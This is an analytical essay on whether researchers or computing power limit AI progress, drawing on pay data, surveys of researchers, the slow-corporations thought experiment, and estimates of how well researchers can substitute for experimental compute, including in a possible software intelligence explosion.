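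Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues have firmer evidence, from American census records on 42,000 AI researchers. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. This premium is far below the offers reported in headlines.

The highest offers may reflect the bidder's position more than the researcher's value. Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals, and researchers care about more than money. One asks in Woo's *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction*, "Why would you go to a less advanced lab just for money?" A lab that is behind has to pay extra to attract researchers, so part of a $200 million offer may be compensation for leaving a better place to work.

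Labs may also be paying for secrets. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, describes companies bidding for training "recipes", which include a model's size, its data mix and the tricks that made it work. Researchers also remember which experiments failed. Zhou Chang, who had led work at Alibaba on models that handle images as well as text, joined ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped the company make a breakthrough in the same area. Either secrets he brought from Alibaba or his own skill could explain this.

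A researcher with rare judgement speeds up AI progress wherever they work, because they make new discoveries. Hiring someone who mainly brings another lab's secrets helps a lagging lab catch up, but may do little for the most advanced models. Those secrets also lose value as methods change.

Companies offer some of this pay to keep researchers away from rivals. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that companies base their offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher. Epoch AI compares the race for researchers to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to act a moment before their competitors, with almost no benefit to society.

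A star's results may also depend on teammates. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* describes research by Boris Groysberg and colleagues, who found that top financial analysts who changed employers performed about as well as before if their teammates moved with them. Several members of Pang's team followed him from Apple to Meta, so Meta may have been paying for an existing team as much as for him. Paying for stars may nevertheless make more sense in AI than elsewhere, according to The Economist.

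Pay has risen for less famous researchers too. In the 华尔街见闻 article, a researcher at a large Chinese company says an ordinary AI researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million the year before. The superstar effect explains large pay gaps between researchers better than it explains a rise for nearly all of them. A broader shortage of researchers would explain the rise, but so would a large increase in investment in companies competing for the same staff.

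### The slow corporations thought experiment

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to judge the value of research labour by comparing three imaginary labs that have very different staff but the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
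| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier lab | Like a frontier lab that has hired rapidly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The different lengths of time stand for different speeds of thought. SlowCorp's week is equivalent to a year in which its staff work 50 times more slowly than NormalCorp's. AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers match the best humans and work 50 times faster.

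Most people expect SlowCorp to get far less from its computing power than NormalCorp does. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. He argues that the step up to AutomatedCorp should help about as much as the step down to SlowCorp hurts, which implies a speedup of at least 10 times. His best guess is 20 times. He says there is no obvious reason why returns to better labour should run out at exactly the human level. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people would see an ordinary human lab much as people see AutomatedCorp.

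The comparison already allows for crowding. Staff numbers fall by a factor of 5 in one case and rise by a factor of 50 in the other. With a λ of 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger, the effects are about equal, because 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. One commenter on the post still thought that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and favored an estimated speedup of 10 over one of 20.

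A more basic objection is that labs already balance their spending on people and computing, so a large cut to either could hurt far more than a large increase would help. Similarly, a wheat farm that loses almost all its water will have a terrible harvest, but a hundred times more water on the same land will barely help. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much for AI, because computing power for research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and 2025, and progress continued throughout.

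Critics reply that this growth was gradual, so researchers had time to adapt. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s for each member of staff, and nobody today knows how to use so many, so much of its imagined failure may come from the sudden change. If labour had always been scarce, SlowCorp would have automated much more of its work and would probably lag by less. If cutting research labour slows progress less than the thought experiment suggests, adding labour would also speed it up less.

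Other objections concern the size of experiments. Many ideas that improve small models don't work in large ones, so labs test new methods near the scale at which they will use them. Total computing power has grown enormously, but the number of experiments near that scale may not have. If the number of those experiments is what limits progress, the growth in computing power since AlexNet doesn't show that labs can progress without balancing researchers and computing power. Greenblatt replies that researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many more experiments close to its size. Some old ideas, including the Transformer, have also kept working at much larger scales.

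The post discusses the most important weakness in its comparison as evidence about exceptional researchers. SlowCorp loses everyone better than the median, including its best people, while AutomatedCorp gains a huge number of excellent researchers who are no better than NormalCorp's best. If a few people produce most of the progress, losing them would be a disaster, but adding thousands of others like them might help much less.

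The thought experiment can't show whether a few exceptional researchers matter more than numbers, because it changes speed, numbers and quality at once. A cleaner version would keep speed the same and compare the harm to NormalCorp from losing its 300 or so most experienced people with the harm from losing half of the other 3,700. Something like the first loss happened at Apple in 2025, when about a dozen important AI researchers and engineers left and the core model team had only 50 to 60 members. Apple could compare the team's results before and after the departures, but it has little reason to publish them.

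## What researchers say limits their work

In 2022, about half of the American AI researchers in one survey said they would spend extra money on hiring colleagues first. In 2024, most of a small group of researchers from leading AI companies thought that waiting for experiments to run would hold them back if they had almost unlimited help. Both groups could be right, because they had very different resources and answered different questions.

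### What they would do with more money

CSET surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results describe the field before the boom in large language models. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team collected email addresses for 27,172 authors at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021. The team added 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry, found through LinkedIn data. Fewer than 2% of the people on the list responded, with 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

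About 52% of respondents said that if the budget of their current or most recent project doubled, they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy more or better computing power, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

This is close to the comparison that identifies a limiting factor, because someone who would rather hire presumably thinks the next dollar does more for the project when it is spent on people. But the 52% combines two answers, and programmers are probably easier to find than experienced AI researchers. Academics may also have had little reason to spend money on computing, because 82% of those surveyed used machines on their own premises for at least some of their work. They reported spending much less than industry researchers on computing but using a similar number of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the chips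 that train AI models). If professors can already use their university's chips for free, they will naturally spend extra money on people.

Respondents also rated how much different factors had mattered to their most significant recent project. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to 90% of them, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing power and 51% for unique data. The 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents rated each factor separately and few people would call skill unimportant to their best work.

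Changes of plan are better evidence because they reflect what people did. Over the previous two years, respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of computing power. They had revised projects about equally often for lack of researchers and for lack of computing power. Still, 76% had revised a project at least sometimes for lack of computing power, though 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

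These answers may understate how far a lack of computing power limits research. A researcher with eight chips doesn't seriously consider a project that needs a thousand, so never has to reject it. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes of such projects. Computing power affected which projects this person chose much more than how much research they did.

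The ranking also changed when respondents chose from resources that the government might provide. Grants got the most votes, with 325, while computing power got 268 and technical staff 148. Gelles and colleagues suggest that computing power is more flexible because people can use it for any calculation, while staff sent by the government might lack the right skills. So researchers who prefer hiring may want to choose particular people rather than just have more staff.

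Researchers who already used a lot of computing power were the main exception. They worried more about not having enough in the future and more often changed their plans because they lacked it. According to CSET's 2023 report on the survey, they also more often made computing power their first priority for extra money. Academics who used the most were the most worried. These researchers may have chosen fields that need a lot of computing power because they already thought it was important.

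Even the heaviest users used little computing power by the standards of a frontier lab. The top group was everyone whose most demanding project had taken more than 50,000 GPU-hours, which six chips could supply in a year. Gelles and colleagues accept that computing power was limiting progress on large, general-purpose models, but say this affected only a small minority of AI researchers. Those researchers, however, matter most for the pace of progress at the frontier.

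### What drove progress in the whole field

Researchers gave computing power a larger role when explaining the whole field's progress. This is clearest in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which ran in the same summer as the CSET survey. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. Random subsets of respondents estimated how much less AI capabilities would have improved if the past decade had gone differently.

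| Input | Imagined change over the past decade | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much, from researchers of the same quality | 25% |
| Computing hardware | Costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Training datasets | Half as much work on their size and availability | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much | 35% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% |

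Hardware seems to matter more than twice as much as researchers, but the two questions describe changes of different sizes. If hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of the actual 20, the same money would have bought a quarter as much computing power, whereas the researcher question removes only half of the researchers.

A rough correction, which AI Impacts doesn't make, is to assume a power law, in which each doubling of hardware costs reduces progress by the same proportion. Two doublings leave 40% of progress, so one leaves about 63% (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4), a loss of about 37%. Hardware then still ranks above researchers, but by much less, and it falls below datasets and algorithms.

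This correction may go too far, because the difference in hardware costs would have grown gradually. If costs fell at a steady rate and labs spent the same amount on hardware every year, they would have bought about 39% as much computing power over the whole period as they really did, not 25%. If progress depends on that total, the power law gives a loss of about 49% for each halving. The 37% figure applies if progress depends on the largest model a lab can afford at the end of the period.

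The 25% figure for researchers is easier to interpret. If progress follows a similar power law, the figure implies an elasticity of about 0.42, so doubling the number of researchers would have raised progress by about a third. Anthropic's spending implies an upper limit of 0.34, but that elasticity is for one lab's research effort, and the survey asked about progress in the whole field. A field might also lose more from halving its researchers than it would gain from doubling them. Because the missing researchers are "of the same quality", the hypothetical field loses half of its exceptional researchers too, so the answer doesn't separate the effect of numbers from that of exceptional talent.

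Algorithmic progress is a result of research more than an input to it, so the 50% for algorithms and the 25% for researchers are not estimates for competing inputs. The two medians are consistent if half as many researchers would have produced about three-quarters as many useful ideas, which the parallelization penalty could explain. The medians for funding and datasets could also be consistent, even though money pays for datasets as well as other things. If datasets cost little for what they contributed, a field with half the money could have protected its work on them and made cuts elsewhere. The medians needn't agree, though, because different people answered the different questions.

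AI Impacts repeated the questions in October 2023 in a larger survey of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. Only some of the 2,778 respondents received these questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that hardware again had the largest estimated effect, while researcher effort and algorithmic progress had the smallest. In 2022, the estimated effect of algorithmic progress had been level with that of datasets. The paper concludes that the fairly even spread of answers counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress. Correcting for the size of the hardware change strengthens that conclusion.

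But many people may have misunderstood the questions. Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. An answer of 100% for researchers means half as many researchers would have made no progress in ten years, which is hard to believe. Some respondents may have estimated how much progress would remain instead of how much would be lost, so someone who meant a loss of 25% would have answered 75%. A few such mistakes would barely change a median, but the surplus of 0% and 100% answers suggests there were more than a few, and less extreme mistakes would be impossible to spot.

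AI Impacts published a fourth survey in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. Neither its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, nor Portfolio's account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives new results for the questions about inputs. The latest reported answers to those questions are therefore from 2023, before most of the growth in staff and computing at frontier labs.

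CSET's respondents gave a similar account of the past when they considered the whole field instead of their own projects. The table shows how many strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress or would drive it in the future.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
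| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

The two 2022 surveys don't really conflict, because hiring can help one project without adding to the field's supply of researchers. The respondents who would have spent their own money on hiring also thought that computing power had contributed most to the field. Growth in the number of researchers came last among their expectations for the next decade.

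The respondents' forecast that computing power would matter less looks doubtful so far, because frontier labs have enormously increased their spending on it. Better algorithms may still matter more, as the respondents expected. The increased spending doesn't rule this out, since labs need a lot of computing power to find and test better algorithms.

### What would hold back a lab with unlimited help

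Neither survey shows what would happen if labs had far more research labour, as they might if AI systems could do the work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about this possibility with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Each interviewee imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, with the same abilities as the originals but thinking 30 times as fast, which gave the company 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had enough extra to run the copies.

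Most of the five said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. Copies could design an experiment and write its code in minutes, but would still have to wait for the results. One said this was already a problem because the company had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power.

The researchers first estimated how much faster the copies would have completed a large project they had worked on. They then estimated the effect on progress at frontier labs.

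| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Time needed for future progress | Gain from running experiments at smaller scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 to 5; 30 in 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | 5 years' progress in 18 months | More than the 1.5× to 2× from avoiding all bugs |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, possibly much more | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 10× |
| 4 | 10× | 3 years' progress in about 4 months; 10 in 3 to 4 years | "Massively" faster |
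| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year; 10 in 1 to 2 | 15% to 20% |

Forethought summarises the overall speed-up as between 2 and 20 times. Faster thinking alone, without the extra copies, would make purely mental work 30 times faster, but all the estimates of overall progress are below 30. Waiting for experiments can explain that gap, while the parallelization penalty can't, because it applies to adding people and not to making each person faster.

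A simple calculation shows how much the researchers disagree about this. If the copies run the same experiments as the original team and do everything else 30 times as fast, a speed-up of 1.5 times means experiments took up about two-thirds of the original project. A speed-up of 10 times means they took up only 7%. Researchers 1 and 4 may have had very different projects in mind, or researcher 4 may have expected the copies to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments and so spend less time waiting.

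The last column supports the second explanation. Researchers who expected large overall gains tended to think that the copies could save a lot of time by running experiments at smaller scales. The time needed to write code often limits small experiments, so fast programmers could run many more of them. But the results may be misleading. One interviewee cited training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that had tested the idea only on the smaller models might have dropped it.

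The five also disagreed about how much better the copies would be at choosing experiments. One thought competent researchers already choose nearly as well as possible. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could help a great deal. Estimates of the gain from allocating people and chips between projects more sensibly ranged from 5% to a factor of 100, though the researcher who gave the highest figure was very unsure of it.

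One interviewee said that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose) more than a shortage of computing power does. A company with plenty of labour could make many more specialised models and find better ways to prompt its existing models, with little extra computing power. Even at a frontier lab, a shortage of researchers may limit some kinds of progress while computing power limits others.

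Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to fade, from 10 times over the first three years' worth of progress to about 3 times over ten years' worth. This would make sense if the copies quickly used up the improvements that need few experiments. But researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speed-ups over longer periods. One interviewee also expected a new approach as important as the Transformer within 3 to 10 years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory research behind it.

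Forethought warns that its five interviewees, who came from its own professional networks, can't represent the field and probably expected faster progress than most researchers do. The scenario also strongly influences the answer, because a company with 900 times as much labour would almost certainly be limited by something else. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that researchers aren't a limiting factor today. The comment about the backlog is more relevant to that question, but it came from one person.

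### Why a professor and a frontier lab can disagree

Two groups can do the same kind of research and have the same opinion of how AI progresses, yet need different resources. If a university group has two students and a set of chips that stands idle every weekend, the professor should hire a third student to use them, because more chips would also stand idle. If experiments at a frontier lab wait in a queue, the lab should buy more chips to shorten it, because a new researcher may only make it longer.

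The size of the imagined change also matters. A lab that adds 10% to its staff can give the new people its neglected projects, but with 900 times as much labour it would run out of work that doesn't depend on experiments. The estimates loosely fit this account. AI Impacts' question about halving the number of researchers gives an elasticity of 0.42, while a 900-fold increase in labour that speeds progress up by 2 to 20 times implies an average elasticity between 0.10 and 0.44. Most of that range is below 0.42, as expected if labour becomes less useful as more is added. But the estimates come from different people in different years, and statistical studies of how well researchers can replace computing power are a more direct test.

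Individual researchers may also be poor judges of what limits a whole lab. They notice when they can't hire someone or when an experiment spends a week in the queue, but they are less likely to notice that two other teams are testing the same idea, or that allocating chips differently would have emptied the queue. Managers see more of this, but none of the three studies was designed to compare their answers with those of other staff.

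Surveys of published authors also miss many of the people whose answers would be most useful. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier labs were probably under-represented in the latest AI Impacts survey, because their companies publish less and less at the conferences and journals the survey samples from.

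## Whether more researchers can make up for limited computing power

A lab that is short of computing power can save some through careful work. Researchers can catch a bug before a run starts, stop a failing experiment early, or try an idea on a model a thousandth of the usual size. But some ideas work only in large models, so testing them requires training one. How much a lab would gain from having far more researchers therefore depends on how far careful work can replace computing power.

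### A worked example

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a lab that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. They are complements when σ is below 1, and the scarcer input then limits how much the lab can produce.

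Economists usually assume that σ stays the same however much the inputs change. With equal weights on researchers and experimental compute, research effort is then

R = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is the number of researchers and E is experimental compute. Both start at 1, so research effort, R, does too. Because L and E have equal weights, a 1% increase in either one initially raises R by 0.5%. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E, a case of the Cobb–Douglas function.

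The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5, because R is then 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E). A lab with ten times the researchers and the same computing power gets 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the research effort. Even with unlimited researchers, it gets only 1 / 0.5, or twice the effort.

| Elasticity of substitution | Half the researchers | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
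|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 1.46× | 4.3× | No ceiling |
| 1 | 71% | 1.41× | 3.2× | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2× |

Losing half the researchers hurts about equally in all three cases, but the gain from having many more differs greatly. A lab that suffers badly from a shortage of researchers may therefore gain little from a huge supply of them.

The elasticity σ hardly matters for ordinary hiring. A lab that doubles its research staff gains between 33% and 46%, and the weight on labour affects that gain more than σ does. The elasticity becomes important when labour grows tenfold or a thousandfold, which no lab could achieve by hiring people but AI systems might make possible.

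### Two estimates from the same four labs

The first direct estimate for frontier AI research came from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a lab responds to a tenfold change in relative prices by using 100 times as much computing power per employee, σ is 2. If it uses ten times as much, σ is 1, and if it uses about three times as much, σ is 0.5. In logarithms this is a straight line:

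ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/c) + constant

Here w is the cost of a researcher and c is the price of computing. Whitfill and Wu gave each lab its own constant and estimated the slope from 27 yearly observations.

The data involved a lot of guesswork. Headcounts came from the market-research firm PitchBook and included staff who do no research. DeepMind and OpenAI had published total staff costs for some years, but the other wage figures came from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of computing was based on rental rates for the chips that each lab had probably been using.

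One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. If both are weighted equally, ten times the researchers with the same computing power would produce 4.6 times the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu's other version of the model replaces computing power with the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its best models. As models grow, each of these experiments needs more computing power. A lab whose experimental compute is three times that of a final training run has enough for three full-size tests, or 300 tests at 1% of full size. If its experimental compute and its final runs both grow a hundredfold, it still has enough for only three full-size tests. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10, which makes researchers and experiments almost perfect complements.

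The answer reverses because computing became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest training runs become 1,000 times bigger, a full-size experiment costs 100 times more. Labs spent a growing share of their money on computing throughout. If computing is the input, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, as they would if it could easily replace people. If experiments are the input, they kept paying for something that had become expensive, which suggests that people couldn't replace it.

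A negative σ makes no sense here, because it would mean that when researchers became more expensive, labs used more of them per experiment to keep costs down. The lowest value the model allows is zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. With the larger standard error, values up to about 0.7 also fit. At 0.7 and equal weights, unlimited researchers could raise research effort fivefold, so even this version allows anything from no gain to a fivefold gain.

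The near-frontier estimate also has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every lab. A different constant fraction wouldn't change the estimates. But assuming any constant fraction also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so only headcount can change the ratio of experiments to staff. The −0.10 therefore means only that, for a given amount of training compute, labs had slightly more staff when researchers were expensive relative to computing. It can't show how labs respond when they can run more near-frontier experiments, because that number never changes in these data.

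Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over time, and it probably did change soon after their data end. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's.

They repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

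| Version of the analysis | σ with computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Researchers may have become better at using chips, which would raise both their pay and the computing power each of them used. For the last row, Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price change that tracked local wages for skilled workers, which a single lab's progress should barely affect.

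They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but measuring one price differently changed the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes researchers and computing power weak complements instead of strong substitutes. Because 0.89 is close to 1, ten times the researchers would still give 2.9 times the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu also give a reason to doubt the version based on computing power. If it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed enormously. This test is weak here, though, because they calculated research computing from training compute. Any error in one is also in the other, and that alone could shift the result.

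Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings "inconclusive". They cite the quality of the data and say it is unclear whether larger training runs require more experimental compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions strong complementarity only as a possibility and leaves experimental compute out of its model. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, Cunningham and Whitfill say the evidence for a bottleneck in experiments, or in any other input they discuss, isn't overwhelming.

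A lab could settle the question by randomly giving its teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of people. Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But doubling is too small a change to reveal much about σ. If labour and computing power had equal weights, a manager would have to distinguish a gain of 33% from one of 46%. Asking about ten times as many researchers would make the difference much larger, but managers have no experience of such a change.

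### How much weight researchers should get

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give researchers far more weight. They use a Cobb–Douglas function, so they assume that σ is 1:

output = A × (computing power)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

A is overall productivity. The weight of 0.8 comes from American statistics for 2017, when payroll made up about 80% of value added in "scientific research and development services", compared with about 55% in the economy as a whole.

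Douglas and Verstyuk compared the model with AI papers, patents and benchmark results, some going back five decades. Computing power doubled roughly every two years, while papers and patents doubled every ten. The weight of 0.2 explains this, because half a doubling of computing power each year contributes a tenth of a doubling of output. Benchmark results improved faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. They suggest that this was because AI had been getting a growing share of all computing power. If the amount used for AI doubled every six months, the model would predict a doubling of output every two and a half years, which is close to the benchmark rate.

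This is some evidence for the weight of 0.2 on computing power but much weaker evidence for the 0.8 on researchers. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that the two weights add up to one, and computing power grew so much faster than the workforce that it accounts for most of the growth in the model. They also measured labour by counting computer scientists and systems analysts, most of whom don't do AI research.

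A weight of 0.8 for researchers is too high for frontier labs. Under the same rule, which sets each input's weight equal to its share of spending, researchers' weight at Anthropic was at most 0.34 in the first half of 2026. Having ten times as many researchers would multiply research effort by 6.3 with a weight of 0.8, but by 2.2 with a weight of 0.34.

Value added is also a misleading measure for companies that rent their chips, because it is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies, including cloud computing. If a lab has sales of $100 million and spends $60 million on rented chips and $30 million on staff, its value added is $40 million. Staff spending is 75% of that, but only a third of the lab's combined spending on staff and computing.

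A weight near 0.8 may still be reasonable for a university group that does mathematical work on a few chips. That would fit the CSET survey, where most respondents wanted to hire before buying computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that the world needs more highly skilled researchers, especially if chips improve more slowly, but their payroll data are a poor basis for applying that conclusion to frontier labs.

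### Experiments and final training runs

Most of a lab's research computing doesn't go into the models it releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at three companies. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax over 12-month periods ending in 2025.

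Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' total spending from their published accounts. To estimate the cost of each final run, they divided the estimated number of operations by the speed at which the chips probably ran, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of about $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12%.

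The remainder also includes the cost of generating training data and of training models that the company never released, so only part of it went to experiments. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments' share of computing operations is probably smaller than their share of spending. Even if the figure were much lower, experiments would still take up a large part of the computing budget.

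These estimates also cast doubt on the fraction that Whitfill and Wu used. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research in 2024. But its final training runs cost only about $500 million, so most of the "training" money must have paid for something else. The reported one-to-three ratio of research to training spending therefore isn't the ratio of experiments to final runs.

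OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on the year's final runs. If it had spent all of that money on experiments that each cost 1% as much as the final runs, it could have run about 940. OpenAI had thousands of employees, so that is less than one experiment per person per year. Researchers can run far more experiments if each one is smaller, so whether more researchers can make up for limited computing power depends heavily on how well small experiments predict results in large models.

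Heavy spending on experiments suggests that labs find them valuable, but it doesn't show that researchers can't replace them. A lab would spend just as much if computing were merely cheap and useful. Labs with good researchers and few chips are a better test of whether researchers can make up for limited computing power.

### Labs with talent but little computing power

If researchers could easily replace computing power, a lab with excellent staff should be able to keep up with rivals that have many more chips. With equal weights and a σ of 2, a lab with a tenth of its rivals' experimental compute could match their research effort with 2.8 times as many researchers. With a σ of 1, it would need ten times as many. With a σ of 0.5, no number of researchers would be enough, because its research effort could never exceed 20% of theirs.

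Several Chinese companies are in roughly this position. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch concludes that such labs probably can't fully make up for a tenfold gap.

A lab with less computing power could close the gap with richer labs by inventing better methods faster than they do. DeepSeek has found several such methods, and a lab with few chips has a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of computing power. But labs with plenty of computing power produced many of the most important advances. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, rules for predicting how performance improves with scale, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

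However, this comparison doesn't hold talent constant. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The richer labs therefore probably have better researchers as well as more chips. If they produce more discoveries, either advantage could explain it.

Smaller labs can also copy other labs' advances. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several rivals produced their own within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But richer labs can copy too, and they keep improving while others catch up.

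Epoch thinks smaller labs gain most from distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It guesses that this can reduce the computing power needed severalfold, but not tenfold. Distillation works less well for very small models. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions, while models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

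It is hard to estimate σ from these labs because copying and distillation let a lab's models improve without its own researchers discovering anything. A small lab that seems to do well with few chips may be benefiting from its rivals' experiments. But it also has less computing power for training its models and serving users, so it could fall behind even if its research were as good as its rivals'.

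How these companies use their chips is more informative. MiniMax and Z.ai have strong reasons to avoid expensive experiments, and they can copy much of what the richest labs discover. Yet they still use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. If clever researchers could easily do without experiments, these labs should already have found out how.

### Would computing power stop a sudden acceleration?

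The largest disagreement about σ is over what would happen if AI systems took over the research. They could then find methods for building better AI systems, which could find still better methods, without any new chips. Tom Davidson calls this a "software intelligence explosion" in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The main objection is that the AI researchers would have to wait for experiments.

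Davidson examines a version of this objection that uses estimates of σ from other industries. In a 2014 study, Oberfield and Raval estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that value would limit AI software progress to about five or six times its current speed. Davidson has heard of economic estimates from roughly 0.45 to 0.87. The table gives his maximum speeds for several values of σ, along with the speeds that a thousandfold increase in research labour would produce.

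| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.67 | 3.8× | 4× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 0.87 | 13× | 102× |
| 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 32× | No maximum |

Davidson thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He argues that limited computing power would then have little effect until labour had grown far more than a thousandfold. But in the table, the results for 0.83 and 1 already differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold.

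One of his arguments is that the manufacturing estimates cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital. Nobody has tested the formula over a thousandfold or millionfold change. This is a good reason not to trust the ceilings, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher, because the formula could just as easily overestimate what extra labour would do.

He also points out that σ tends to be higher over longer periods, because companies reorganise their work to suit whatever they have most of. A factory can't use a sudden influx of workers until it has changed its production line. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days, but they would still need to find out which new ways of working produce good results, and that may require experiments.

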